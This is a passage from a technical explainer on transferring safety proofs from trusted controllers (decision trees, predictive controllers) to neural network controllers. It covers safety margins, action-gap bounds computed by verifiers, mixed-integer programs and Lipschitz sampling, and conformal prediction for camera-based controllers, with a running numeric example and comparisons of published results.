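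|f(x, u + e) - f(x, u)| ≤ Lᵤ |e|

An action error of ε can therefore move the next state by at most Lᵤε. If the original disturbance is at most W, the engineer verifies the tree with a bound of W + Lᵤε to cover both the disturbance and the action error. In the running example Lᵤ is 1, so an action error of 0.48 acts like an extra wind of 0.48.

In other systems the conversion can make the error much smaller. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) apply it to a simulated chemical reactor in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*. The state is four concentrations, and the action is the concentration of one chemical in the feed. They allow an action error of 0.05, a tenth of the action's range. Because Lᵤ is also 0.05, this error moves the state by at most 0.0025 per step. They add 0.001 for other disturbances, for a total of 0.0035.

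The conversion loses the direction of the error. In another of their examples, a drone moves only up and down, with a permitted thrust error of 3 newtons. Over a 0.05-second time step, this error changes the drone's speed by up to 0.15 metres per second and, in their model, doesn't change its altitude. The inflated disturbance has a radius of 0.15 in every direction, so the proof also has to cover altitude errors that can't occur. When the dynamics are linear, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, an engineer can avoid this by using the exact set of shifts Be for the permitted errors e.

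The margin has to cover the gap plus every other source of error. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) divides the margin explicitly for a robot arm. The designer chooses a total disturbance that the controller can tolerate and subtracts the mismatch between the model and the real robot, and the copy's error has to fit into what is left. In the running example, a wind of up to 0.1 leaves the five-leaf tree 0.6 of its margin of 0.7, which still covers the gap of 0.48. A wind of up to 0.3 leaves only 0.4, which is less than the gap, so the proof no longer carries over.

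The robot paper also measures the copy's error differently. It compares the next states that the two actions lead to, so a large difference between the actions counts for little if it hardly affects the robot. If the controllers act on noisy measurements, the bound on the gap has to hold at every possible measured state, including some just outside I.

### Why comparing the two runs gives less

A more obvious approach is to start both controllers in the same state and bound how far apart their runs can drift. Let L be the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the current state. The error at the last step shifts the state by up to Lᵤε. The error one step earlier has had time to grow by a factor of L, the one before that by L², and so on. After n steps the total is at most

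(Lⁿ - 1)/(L - 1) × Lᵤ × ε

In the running example, L = 1.5 and Lᵤ = 1. With ε = 0.05 and n = 10, the formula gives a drift bound of about 5.7, almost three times the width of the safe set. The five-leaf tree is within 0.3 of 0 after its first step, so the formula can show that the network is safe only while the drift bound is at most 0.7, which holds for five steps. The margin theorem guarantees safety at the same ε for all time, because with errors of up to 0.05 the tree never leaves [-0.35, 0.35] once it is inside.

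The formula gives such a poor result because it ignores feedback and treats the actions as a fixed list. In the closed loop, when an error pushes the state to 0.35, the tree takes its action for 0.35, which pushes the state back. For a tree, the formula is also too optimistic, because it assumes that both runs receive the same actions apart from the error. Once a threshold separates the two runs, the five-leaf tree's outputs for them differ by a further 0.6.

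The formula is more useful over short periods. Alsmeier and colleagues apply it inside a predictive controller, which uses a model to plan its next several actions, carries out the first, and then plans again from the new state. The planned states must stay at least as far from the limits as the drift given by the formula. For the drone, L is 1.05 and the plan covers 30 steps, so the drift reaches 9.41 near the end of the plan. That removes about 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the speed range. The loss is large, but it doesn't grow as the drone flies on, because the drift restarts from zero with each new plan.

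Ferlez, Sun and Shoukry (2020), in *Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Architectures for Control of Nonlinear Systems*, work in continuous time and bound the drift over one sampling period of τ seconds. If two controllers' actions differ by at most μ, the states they lead to can drift apart by up to Kᵤ × μ × τ × e^(Kₓτ) in that period, where Kᵤ and Kₓ limit how fast the system's rate of change varies with the action and the state. The paper requires this drift to be smaller than a margin δ. The trusted controller has to meet its specification with δ to spare. It also has to bring any state within δ of the boundary to at least δ inside it within τ seconds, so that the exponential covers only one period however long the system runs.

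Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) note in a longer version, *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, that the network meets the specification "albeit non-robustly". The same is true of the margin theorem. The gap of 0.48 uses up most of the five-leaf tree's margin of 0.7, leaving the network a guaranteed margin of only 0.22. The network may well tolerate more (here it tolerates 0.7), but showing this would take a separate proof.

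### When trajectory bounds work

Two runs stay close if the system is incrementally stable, meaning that the effect of each error fades over time. Simchowitz and colleagues assume this property. If differences shrink by a factor r < 1 at every step, the total drift is at most Lᵤε × (1 + r + r² + ...) = Lᵤε / (1 - r), however long the run.

*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) uses a weaker condition for predictive controllers. It assumes that for any planned state z with action v, and any nearby actual state x, some correction to v makes the next two states closer together than z and x. This correction is used only in the proof, to show that the controller can always repair its plan after an error. The safety distance in the plan then grows in proportion to (1 - √ρᵏ)/(1 - √ρ) at step k, where ρ < 1 is roughly the factor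 by which the squared distance shrinks per step. This has a limit as k grows, unlike the growth formula with L = 1.5.

In the running example, v - 1.2(x - z) is such a correction. The difference between x and z then shrinks to 30% of its previous size at every step, so √ρ is 0.3. With ε = 0.05, the drift never exceeds 0.05/0.7, or about 0.071, compared with 5.7 after ten steps without the correction.

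A tree with constant leaves doesn't make this correction, so within a leaf box the growth formula is exact rather than pessimistic. For example, when both runs start at 0.1, the five-leaf tree's state after three steps is about -0.263 and the network's is 0.003. These states are far apart, but both runs stay well inside the safe set. This is why the theorem uses a set that contains both runs instead of the distance between them.

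The trajectory bound would work if someone proved that differences between the two runs shrink in the network's closed loop. Here they shrink by 70% per step, so with a gap of 0.48 the runs are never more than 0.48/0.7, or about 0.69, apart. But showing this takes a closed-loop proof about the network, which the engineer hoped to avoid.

Linear functions at the leaves work better. A tree with a single leaf that outputs -x halves the difference between two states at every step. It maps [-1, 1] into [-0.5, 0.5], so its margin is 0.5, the same as the three-leaf tree's. Its gap to the network is only 0.2, so its proof carries over to the network, and the network's run stays within 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of the tree's run from the same start. With more leaves, the linear functions have to meet, or nearly meet, at the thresholds, because a jump there would again push neighbouring states apart.

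### Networks that copy predictive controllers

Researchers have long applied this logic to networks that copy a trusted predictive controller. The predictive controller has to plan at every step, and the network can output nearly the same action much faster. In the reactor studied by Alsmeier and colleagues, the predictive controller takes 20.7 milliseconds per action on average and the network takes 0.59.

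The designer of a robust predictive controller can build in a margin from the start by requiring the plan to stay far enough from the limits to cover errors up to a chosen size. The set of states from which a valid plan exists then serves as I, because the controller keeps the state inside it if errors stay within that size. Hertneck and colleagues first choose the permitted error η, then design a controller that tolerates it, and then train a network to match that controller within η at all relevant states.

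For linear systems, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) derives a permitted error for an ordinary predictive controller designed without an extra safety distance. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) allows any trusted controller that tolerates errors up to a known size, and adds a switch to a simple linear controller near the goal. The table lists what each of the four results needs.

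| Work | What the system and trusted controller need | What the network needs | What then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues | Nonlinear system in which a correction can bring nearby runs together; limited sensitivity to the action; a final set for the plan that absorbs the remaining error | Error at most η at all relevant states | The limits on state and action hold, and the state settles in a region around the goal |
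| Fabiani and Goulart | Linear system; the predictive controller brings the state to the goal exponentially fast and can always find a plan | Error below a threshold; near the goal, an error that also changes slowly with the state | The state stays within its limits and converges to the goal |
| Schwan and colleagues | Linear system; the trusted controller tolerates errors up to a known size and brings the state into a small set around the goal | Error below that size; a linear controller takes over inside the small set | The state converges to the goal |
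| Alsmeier and colleagues | Smooth nonlinear system; a predictive controller that tolerates ε plus some noise and changes abruptly only on a negligible set of states | Error at most ε, which follows from dense training data and limits on how fast both controllers' outputs change | The limits hold and the system is stable, with probability 1 |

The last row includes a probability because the bound on the network's error can fail at states where the predictive controller's output isn't smooth. Alsmeier and colleagues assume that the set of these states has zero volume and that random noise with a continuous distribution acts on the system at every step, so the chance of landing on one is zero. Without the noise, a run could in principle hit one.

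Schwan and colleagues switch between the network and the linear controller, so their theorem covers the combination and doesn't apply to the network deployed alone. The theorem bounds the error on a polyhedron of states and also assumes that the closed loop stays there. This assumption holds if the trusted controller never leaves the polyhedron under errors of the permitted size, but it isn't guaranteed for an arbitrary box around the goal, for the same reason that the tree's own states weren't enough.

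### How large a margin these methods find

The threshold of Fabiani and Goulart comes from a Lyapunov function V, for which they use the predictive controller's optimal cost. The trusted controller shrinks V to at most γV at each step, with γ < 1, and an error of size e adds at most K × e, where K depends on how steep V is and how strongly the action affects the state. If V is at most c at the current state, it is therefore at most γc + Ke at the next one. The set where V ≤ c is invariant if

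e ≤ (1 - γ)c / K

This formula can underestimate the margin. If the trusted controller in the running example is u = -1.2x and V = x² on [-1, 1], then γ is 0.09, K is 2 and c is 1, so the formula gives a margin of 0.455. The true margin is 0.7, since the controller maps [-1, 1] into [-0.3, 0.3]. With V = |x|, the formula gives exactly 0.7. A test can therefore fail because V was a poor choice.

Fabiani and Goulart tested six systems of masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and actions of at most 1 in size. The largest errors of their networks ranged from 0.002 to 0.283, and the thresholds ranged from 0.47 to 1.78, so all six networks passed easily. However, two of them failed the condition near the goal, although they performed almost as well as the predictive controller in simulation.

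These large thresholds reflect the systems more than the networks. In two systems the threshold was above 1, the size of the largest permitted action. A controller that always outputs 0 would pass the same test there, because it never differs from the predictive controller by more than 1. That is plausible, since the dampers bring the masses to rest without any control. An unstable system like the running example is a harder test, because any valid margin there has to exclude a controller that always outputs 0, which is unsafe. The thresholds also aren't fully proved, because they use numerical estimates of c and of the steepness of V.

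For the reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues permitted an error of 0.05, far above the largest error in 16,000 simulated steps, which was 0.00086. But their bound on the error at every state relies on an estimate of how fast the predictive controller's output changes, which they measured at 10,000 points. If the output changes faster somewhere between those points, the bound may fail there, and so may the safety guarantee that depends on it.

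A margin must also be large enough that training can bring the network's error within it. Hertneck and colleagues point out that some earlier guarantees held only for errors too small to achieve in practice. In their procedure, the designer reduces η and redesigns the controller until the final part of the plan can absorb errors of size η, and retrains the network until its error is small enough.

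### What changes when the tree is the copy

The margin theorem requires a safety margin for one controller and a bound on the gap between the two. Its proof doesn't depend on which controller came first, so the theorem also applies when the trusted controller is a tree distilled from the network. But the conditions are harder to satisfy in this direction.

The designer of a predictive controller chooses its margin, whereas a distilled tree's margin depends on how training turns out, because neither CART nor VIPER selects thresholds to keep the closed loop far from the edge of the safe set. The tree might have no margin, or be so hard to analyse that nobody finds an invariant set. When the test fails, the engineer can retrain either controller. Fabiani and Goulart suggest adding the state with the largest error to the training data. For a tree, that would mean a new split near this state.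 An engineer could also train the network to imitate the tree more closely, but the proof would then cover the retrained network, not the original.

The tree's jumps also limit how small the gap can get. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so if the tree's action jumps by J at a threshold, the network's output there is at least J/2 away from the action on one side. The three-leaf tree jumps by 1, so its gap to any ReLU network is at least 0.5, which is its entire margin. The five-leaf tree jumps by 0.6, so its gap is at least 0.3.

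Choosing better thresholds doesn't help the three-leaf tree. Suppose it outputs 0 between -c and c, -a above c, and a below -c. Consider three of its states:

- At x = c, the tree moves the state to 1.5c, so the margin is at most 1 - 1.5c. The gap there is 1.2c. For the gap to fit, c can be at most 1/2.7, or about 0.37.
- At x = 1, the tree moves the state to 1.5 - a, so the margin is at most a - 0.5.
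- Just above x = c, the tree outputs -a and the network about -1.2c, so the gap is at least a - 1.2c. For this to be at most a - 0.5, c has to be at least 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42.

No c satisfies both limits, so no tree of this shape passes, although the three-leaf tree in the example is safe when deployed. Carrying a proof over to the network takes a finer tree than deploying the tree itself, and the difference can be very large in higher dimensions. If the network's output varies with all the state variables, halving the gap of a tree with constant leaves requires roughly halving the width of each leaf box in every direction. With four state variables, the verifier then has to handle about 16 times as many leaves.

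The tree's proof may also not establish convergence. Most of the results for predictive controllers show that the network brings the state to the goal or close to it, because the trusted controller does so. In the running example, a tree with constant leaves keeps the state moving around 0 forever, so its proof can't show that the network's state converges to 0, even though it does. Fabiani and Goulart's condition near the goal also fails. In the middle leaf, the network's output of -1.2x shrinks the state, while the tree's output of 0 lets it grow.

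Controllers that choose among discrete actions need a different kind of margin. A cart-pole controller pushes with full force to the left or right, so two controllers either agree at a state or differ by the largest possible amount. A margin that covered a full reversal at every state would mean that every sequence of pushes is safe, and neither controller would need a proof. The engineer can instead use the permitted actions, those that keep the next state in I, like the intervals for the running example. If the network's action is permitted at every state in I, the same induction proves the network safe. The network can disagree with the tree at states where both pushes are permitted, but at all other states in I it must choose the one permitted push.

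## Computing the largest action gap between tree and network

The margin theorem requires a number ε such that the network's action is within ε of the tree's at every state in I. This ε is easier to compute when the tree has constant leaves, because only the network's output varies within each leaf box.

### Bounding the gap leaf by leaf

The procedure uses a network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a region of inputs:

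1. Intersect each leaf box with I, and skip the leaf if nothing is left. This also gives the outermost leaf boxes, which extend to infinity, a finite size.
2. Use the verifier to compute a lower bound l and an upper bound h on the network's output over the intersection.
3. Compare both with the leaf's action a. The difference in this leaf is at most the larger of h - a and a - l.
4. Take the largest result over all leaves as ε, and check that it is no larger than the tree's margin.

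If the action has several components, each one needs its own bounds, and the engineer has to measure the gap in the same way as the margin. Two common measures of the difference, the size of its largest component and its Euclidean length, give different numbers.

The table shows the calculation for the running example with I = [-1, 1]. The rows for negative x mirror those for positive x, except that the spike network has no spike there.

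| Tree and network | Leaf box | Tree's action | Range of the network's output | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three leaves, N(x) = -1.2x | -1/3 to 1/3 | 0 | -0.4 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Three leaves, N(x) = -1.2x | 1/3 to 1 | -1 | -1.2 to -0.4 | 0.6 |
| Five leaves, N(x) = -1.2x | -0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | -0.24 to 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Five leaves, N(x) = -1.2x | 0.2 to 0.6 | -0.6 | -0.72 to -0.24 | 0.36 |
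| Five leaves, N(x) = -1.2x | 0.6 to 1 | -1.2 | -1.2 to -0.72 | 0.48 |
| Five leaves, spike network | 0.6 to 1 | -1.2 | -1.2 to 0.5 | 1.7 |

The largest differences are the gaps used in the margin test. For N(x) = -1.2x, the five-leaf tree passes that test and the three-leaf tree fails it. For the spike network, an exact verifier also returns a state, such as 0.9, where the network outputs 0.5.

An engineer can test such a state by running the network from it for one step. The spike network leaves the safe set from 0.9, so the failure is real. The network N(x) = -1.2x stays safe from 1/3, the three-leaf tree's worst state, so the gap there is not evidence that this network is unsafe.

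A tree with L leaves needs 2L bounds for each component of the action. The tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted for HalfCheetah has 4,879 leaves, so it would need 9,758 bounds per component. The calculations are independent and can run in parallel. Each covers only a small box, which usually makes it easier than a single calculation over all of I.

If the leaves hold linear functions, the verifier should bound the difference between the network and the leaf's function directly, because bounding the two separately gives a much looser result. For example, the single-leaf tree that outputs -x differs from the network by -0.2x, so the largest gap on [-1, 1] is 0.2. Separate bounds of [-1.2, 1.2] for the network and [-1, 1] for the tree allow a gap of 2.2.

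### When the gap exceeds the margin

A verifier's bounds can be wider than the network's true range, but this doesn't matter if ε is still below the margin. If ε isn't below the margin, and the verifier hasn't found a state where the difference is actually too large, the engineer can split the leaf box into smaller pieces and bound the network's output on each. This doesn't change the tree, so its margin stays valid.

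If the gap really is too large, the engineer can change the tree. Within a leaf box, the largest gap between a constant action and the network's output is at least half the range of that output, and the midpoint of the range achieves this minimum. Splitting the outer leaves of the three-leaf tree at 2/3 and -2/3 and using midpoints gives actions of -0.6 between 1/3 and 2/3 and -1 above 2/3. The new tree passes because its gap of 0.4 is below its margin of 0.5.

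For continuous actions, CART normally gives each leaf the average of its training labels rather than the midpoint, and that average lies close to the labels where most of the training states were. Replacing the averages with midpoints after training takes little compute, but it produces a new controller, so the engineer has to recompute the margin. In the original five-leaf tree, midpoints would halve the gap from 0.48 to 0.24 but also reduce the margin from 0.7 to 0.46, so the margin would still exceed the gap by 0.22.

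Changing the leaf's action only changes how the network's action is split between "tree" and "error", so the safety margin stays at 0.22. In the outer leaf, the highest state is 1 and the network's highest output is -0.72, so the next state is at most 1.5 - 0.72 = 0.78, which is 0.22 below the limit.

The same cancellation happens in every leaf if the engineer uses a separate bound for each leaf and direction. The engineer then tests whether the next state stays in I for every state in the box and every action between l and h. The tree supplies the boxes and helped find I, but its actions no longer matter. The test is pessimistic because it combines the worst state in the box with the worst action in the range, even if the network never takes that action in that state. This is why the three-leaf tree's proof carries over only after the engineer cuts its outer box in half.

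The engineer can also retrain either controller and repeat the calculation.

### How a verifier bounds the network's output

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, starts with the range of each input and computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer. For N(x) = -1.2x, built from two ReLU units, this gives exactly the ranges in the table.

Interval arithmetic gives very loose bounds on the spike network, which has four more ReLU units with slopes of about 15,800. These units nearly cancel each other everywhere except at the spike, but interval arithmetic treats their ranges as unrelated and adds up the worst cases. On the leaf box from 0.6 to 1, its upper bound on the output is about 3,145, while the true maximum is 0.5. Even between 0.9011 and 1, where the network's output is -1.2x, the bound is above 3,100.

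Linear bounds are better because they keep track of how each neuron depends on the network's input. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between l and h, with l below zero and h above it, the unit's output lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (h, h). It is also at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative needs no approximation. Between 0.9011 and 1 all four extra units are on, so the linear bounds are exact there.

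When linear bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem. Cutting the leaf box at the four states where the extra units switch on gives five pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its extremes there are at the ends. Its highest value is 0.5, which proves that the gap is exactly 1.7.

Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, compared such methods on networks with 60 hidden neurons that copy a predictive controller. For networks with six layers of ten neurons, the computed output range averaged 130 wide with interval arithmetic and 23 with their most precise method, which solves an exact problem for each neuron. For networks with a single layer of 60, the widths were 33 and 29. Interval arithmetic gets worse with depth because each layer's overestimate feeds into the next.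 On the deep networks, the precise method took 5.5 seconds on average, and interval arithmetic took 0.04.

### The exact worst case as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1, and the rest can be any number. If all the constraints are linear, standard solvers can find the exact optimum, given enough time. Schwan et al. and Fabiani and Goulart both use such programs to compute the largest difference between a ReLU network and a predictive controller.

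Each ReLU unit gets a variable β that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's input z lies between l and h, its output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hβ, y ≤ z - l(1 - β)

When β = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z. When β = 0, the first and third force y to equal 0. Chaining these conditions through the layers describes the whole network exactly.

The tree needs one such variable per leaf, and exactly one of them must be 1. The state must then lie in that leaf's box, and the leaf's action becomes the tree's action. Schwan and colleagues prove that this kind of description works for continuous piecewise linear functions. A tree, however, jumps at its thresholds, so a state exactly on a threshold belongs to two closed boxes, and the solver may pick either action. This does not distort the largest gap. The network's output is continuous, so the gap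 approaches the larger of the two differences at states just beside the threshold.

The solver then searches for the state with the largest difference. It first lets every β take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound on the answer. Then it splits the problem into two branches, one with a single β fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1, and repeats the process on each. It can drop a branch as soon as the branch's upper bound is below the largest difference already found. For a tree, fixing the leaf variables first is the same as the leaf-by-leaf procedure, except that the solver can skip leaves that can't contain the worst state.

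Tight limits l and h speed up the solver, because they give tight upper bounds and let it drop branches earlier. Schwan and colleagues warn that very large constants like these can also make the calculation numerically unstable. A solver accepts a β that is slightly off 0 or 1, and a large h multiplies that error. An ε that is barely below the margin therefore needs a check with exact or outward-rounded arithmetic.

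Solving two problems for each component of the action gives the largest difference in each direction, which is useful when only one direction is dangerous.

Schwan and colleagues applied the method to an electronic power converter with two state variables, current and voltage, and one action. Their predictive controller tolerates action errors of up to 0.1. They trained a network with two layers of 50 neurons on 5,000 samples of this controller. The solver found a largest error of 0.073, so the controller's guarantee carries over to the network. An earlier, smaller network that copied a different predictive controller for the same converter had a largest error of 0.24, at zero current and 6.79 volts. That predictive controller had no built-in tolerance for action errors, so they verified the network's stability by another method.

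Fabiani and Goulart computed the largest error for six systems of masses, springs and dampers, which took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes per system on a laptop. Adding a second action to the smallest system raised the time from 13 to 225 seconds, although both networks had 40 hidden neurons. The number of state variables had much less effect on the time. Fabiani and Goulart also tried to write out the predictive controllers as explicit lists of linear pieces. This worked for the two smallest systems, with 2,235 and 9,161 pieces, but they stopped the other four calculations after an hour.

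### How far the exact method scales

Schwan and colleagues found that solution time grows exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. Increasing the number of state variables does not add binary variables.

Sosnin and Tsay tested the limits more systematically, on a linear system with four state variables and two actions. They trained 100 deep networks (six layers of ten neurons) and 100 wide ones (a single layer of 60), and gave the solver an hour for each problem. The first two rows of the table show for how many networks the solver found the largest error. The last two rows are for bounding how far the system can move in one direction in four steps with the network in control, a problem with no predictive controller. The ranges cover the different methods for computing l and h. The times are averages over the problems that the solver finished with every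 method, and exclude the time for computing l and h.

| Problem | Networks | Solved within an hour | Average solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error against the predictive controller | Six layers of 10 | 63 to 73 of 100 | 15 to 21 minutes |
| Largest error against the predictive controller | One layer of 60 | 19 to 25 of 100 | 30 to 45 minutes |
| State after four steps | Six layers of 10 | 73 to 100 of 100 | 6 seconds to 17 minutes |
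| State after four steps | One layer of 60 | All 100 | 8 to 76 seconds |

Sosnin and Tsay suggest that the predictive controller causes most of the difficulty in the first problem, where the success rate was only 19 to 25% for networks with 60 neurons. The controller plans nine steps ahead, and its description needs 0-or-1 variables for the limits on the state and action at each step. The same wide networks were easy in the four-step problem, even though it contains four copies of the network.

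A tree replaces that part with a constant action per leaf, so comparing the network with a tree should be closer to the easier problem. This is an inference, since the four-step problem bounds a different quantity and neither problem involves a tree. A tree with thousands of leaves would also add thousands of variables to a single program, or require solving thousands of small programs in turn. With small trees, the network's size probably limits the method.

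Spending more time computing l and h helped with the four-step problem. With the most precise limits, the solver finished all 100 deep networks in about six seconds each, but computing the limits took 19 minutes per network. Limits computed for the whole of I can be reused in every problem about the same network over that region, so the extra time can be worthwhile when the tree has many leaves. Computing limits separately for each leaf makes them tighter but requires a new calculation for each one.

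### Samples plus a limit on the slope

The third method works without a solver. It needs a Lipschitz constant L for the network, a number such that the outputs at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between the states. If s is a sampled state and a is the action of the leaf that contains x, then

|N(x) - a| ≤ |N(s) - a| + L × |x - s|

The first term is a measurement, and the second accounts for the unsampled states around s. The tree's action is the same throughout the leaf, so only the network's constant appears.

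In the running example, L is 1.2. If 200 samples are spaced 0.01 apart from -0.995 to 0.995, every state in [-1, 1] is within 0.005 of a sample. The largest difference between the five-leaf tree and the network on these samples is 0.474, at 0.605. Adding 1.2 × 0.005 = 0.006 gives 0.48, which equals the exact gap.

When a threshold lies between two samples, the sample nearest to x may be in the neighbouring leaf. The formula still holds as long as a is the tree's action at x. The engineer should therefore compare the network's action at each sample with the action of every leaf that contains points the sample has to cover.

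The samples alone would miss the spike, because the two nearest are at 0.895 and 0.905, where the spike network behaves like -1.2x. But the network's Lipschitz constant is about 15,800, so the formula adds 79 instead of 0.006, and the check correctly fails. Reducing this term to 0.22, the difference between the five-leaf tree's margin and its gap to -1.2x, would take about 72,000 samples, some of which would land on the spike.

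The guarantee therefore holds only if the constant is a valid upper limit on the network's slope. An engineer who estimated the slope from the 200 samples would get 1.2 and wrongly conclude that the spike network had been proved safe. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices and the largest slopes of its activation functions gives a proven upper limit. For -1.2x with two ReLU units, the product is 2.4, twice the true value. This only raises the gap in the example to 0.486, but for deep networks the product can be far too large.

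### The cost of covering every state

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A spacing of 0.01 on a range of width 2 takes 200 samples for one state variable and 200⁴ = 1.6 billion for four. Alsmeier and colleagues measured 0.59 milliseconds per output for their network. At that speed, computing 1.6 billion outputs one at a time would take about 11 days, although a computer can process many at once. The added term also doubles, because the centre of a grid cell is 0.01 from its nearest corner in four dimensions, compared with 0.005 in one.

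Even spacing often uses more samples than necessary. In the running example, one sample at the centre of each of the five leaf boxes is enough. At 0.8 the network's output is -0.96, which differs from the leaf's action by 0.24, and every state in the box is within 0.2 of this sample. The bound is again 0.24 + 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.48. For a curved network, the engineer can start with one sample per leaf and add more only where the bound exceeds the margin. A tree's leaves already divide the state space. Alsmeier and colleagues mention a similar division as future work, because a single constant for all states is pessimistic wherever the controller changes slowly.

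They use the method to compare a network with a predictive controller. Both controllers can change between samples, so both constants count. If the error on the training data is at most ε₀ and every state is within δ of a training state, the error anywhere is at most

ε₀ + (L_network + L_controller) × δ

The bound can fail if the predictive controller's action jumps between the state and its training state. Dense sampling can't rule this out because nobody knows where those jumps are, whereas a tree's jumps occur at known thresholds.

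For their reactor, the numbers were as follows:

- They reserved 0.01 of the permitted error of 0.05 for the error on the training data.
- The predictive controller's estimated constant was 3.15. They kept the network's constant below 3.5 by limiting its weights during training.
- These values require a training state within 0.0060 of every state, which took 6,417,883 training states. Computing the predictive controller's actions for all of them, one at a time at its average speed, would take about 37 hours.
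- The trained network, with three layers of 32 neurons, had a largest error of 0.0014 on the training data, so the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.041 if the estimated constant is right.

The same calculation for a tree would not need the estimated constant, which is the weakest part of the argument. With only the network's constant of 3.5, the samples could be 1.9 times as far apart, so four dimensions would require about 13 times fewer samples, or roughly 490,000. However, the sampled error would be much larger than 0.0014, because a tree with constant leaves approximates the network's output in steps.

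The computation required depends on more than the number of state variables. Alsmeier and colleagues' drone has only two, but it needed 1,231,052 training states. Its controllers are steep, with constants set at 20 and 25. Of the permitted error of 3 newtons, they reserved 2 for the training error, which left only 1 for the changes between samples.

Both networks did better in simulation than their guarantees require. The reactor's largest test error was 0.00086, about 48 times smaller than the guaranteed bound of 0.041, and no run broke a limit. Part of that difference arises because the guarantee must cover every state. But the test also missed the largest known error, 0.0014, which the same network makes on its training data. The drone's largest test error, 1.35 newtons, was likewise below the 1.92 newtons on its training data.

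## When the gap can only be estimated from samples

The methods for bounding the action gap at every state all need a description of the network as a function of the state variables. A network that reads camera images doesn't have one, because nobody has an equation for the image the camera takes in each state. Combining samples with a slope limit doesn't help either, because the limit would have to cover how fast the image changes with the state, and a pixel can switch from black to white when an edge moves slightly. Engineers can still run the network and compare it with its distilled copy, but only from the starting states they try, and they need a statistical argument to cover the rest.

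### Sixty runs and the 58th smallest difference

Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, made this argument for controllers of a pendulum, a mountain car, and a cart and pole. Each controller reads a camera image and some velocities. The pendulum's image has 64 × 64 pixels, which makes 4,096 inputs. Geng and colleagues trained small networks, with two layers of 20 neurons, to choose nearly the same actions from the state variables alone. These copies are networks rather than trees, but the transfer problem is the same. The method has five steps:

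1. Divide the starting states into regions and train one or more copies.
2. Compute the copy's reachable sets with POLAR, a verifier for small networks in closed loop.
3. In each region, draw 60 random starts, run both controllers from each, and record the largest difference between the two runs.
4. Take the 58th smallest of these 60 differences as the bound.
5. Widen the copy's reachable sets by the bound and check that the last one lies inside the goal set.

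Step 4 uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose an engineer draws a 61st start at random. All 61 differences come from the same distribution, so the new difference is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the ranking. It exceeds the 58th smallest of the others only if it takes one of the top three places, which has a probability of 3/61, or 4.9%. For k runs and a permitted failure probability α, the rank is (k + 1)(1 - α), rounded up. Here, 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, which rounds up to 58. With fewer than 19 runs, the rank would exceed the number of runs, so there would be no finite bound at the 95% level.

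The argument requires independent runs, with starts drawn from the same distribution as the new start. The steps within a run aren't independent, so each run gives only one number, the largest difference at any step. The runs must also be separate from the copy's training data. Geng and colleagues retrain a copy when its bound is too large and then measure it again on new runs. Repeating this until the bound is small favours copies that did well by chance, so an engineer who works this way should draw one more set of runs after the last retraining and compute the final bound from those.

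### How much the method verified

Geng and colleagues tried two ways of widening the reachable sets. One measures the distance between the two runs' states and adds it to each set. The other measures the difference between the two controllers' actions and adds it to the copy's output inside the reachability calculation, as in the margin theorem.

They divided the starting states into thousands of small cells and verified each one separately. For comparison, they simulated ten runs of the image controller from each cell and counted the cell as truly safe if all ten ended in the goal set. The first number in each table entry is the true positive rate, the share of truly safe cells that the method verified. The second is the precision, the share of verified cells that were truly safe. "Several" means four copies for the pendulum and the cart and pole, and ten for the mountain car.

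| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction without a copy | 65.6% / 99.98% | 46.9% / 99.2% | 67.0% / 100% |
| Widening by states, one copy | 46.6% / 98.8% | 72.2% / 96.2% | 72.3% / 99.99% |
| Widening by states, several copies | 79.4% / 99.85% | 72.1% / 97.9% | 74.5% / 100% |
| Widening by actions, one copy | 6.0% / 100% | 10.5% / 99.99% | 65.5% / 100% |
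| Widening by actions, several copies | 40.5% / 99.97% | 26.6% / 100% | 72.4% / 100% |

Widening by actions verified far fewer cells on the pendulum and the mountain car. Geng and colleagues explain that a single copy can't match the image controller's actions closely enough, so the bound is large and the reachable sets become too wide. The calculation also adds the action bound at every step, as if every error pushed in the worst direction. The distance between two real runs, however, already includes the corrections both controllers make.

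In the running example, the network is N(x) = -1.2x, the copy is u = -x, and the starting states are in [-1, 1]. The largest difference between the network's and the copy's actions is 0.2, and so is the largest distance between their states when they start from the same point. After five steps, the copy's reachable set is within 0.031 of 0. Widening that set by the largest distance between states gives a bound of 0.231. Using the action difference instead gives 0.419, because each step halves the previous error and adds up to another 0.2. The network's state is within 0.003 of 0 after the same five steps.

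Noise in the images also reduces the number of verified cells. When Geng and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pendulum's state before generating the image, the true positive rate for widening by states with several copies fell from 79% to 53%, while precision stayed at 100%.

### One random start or every start

Conformal prediction gives a probability for one new run, but Geng and colleagues claim in their theorem that, with probability at least 95%, the widened sets contain every state the image controller can reach from any start in the region. Their proof applies conformal prediction to a random start and then wrongly concludes that the same probability holds for all runs at once.

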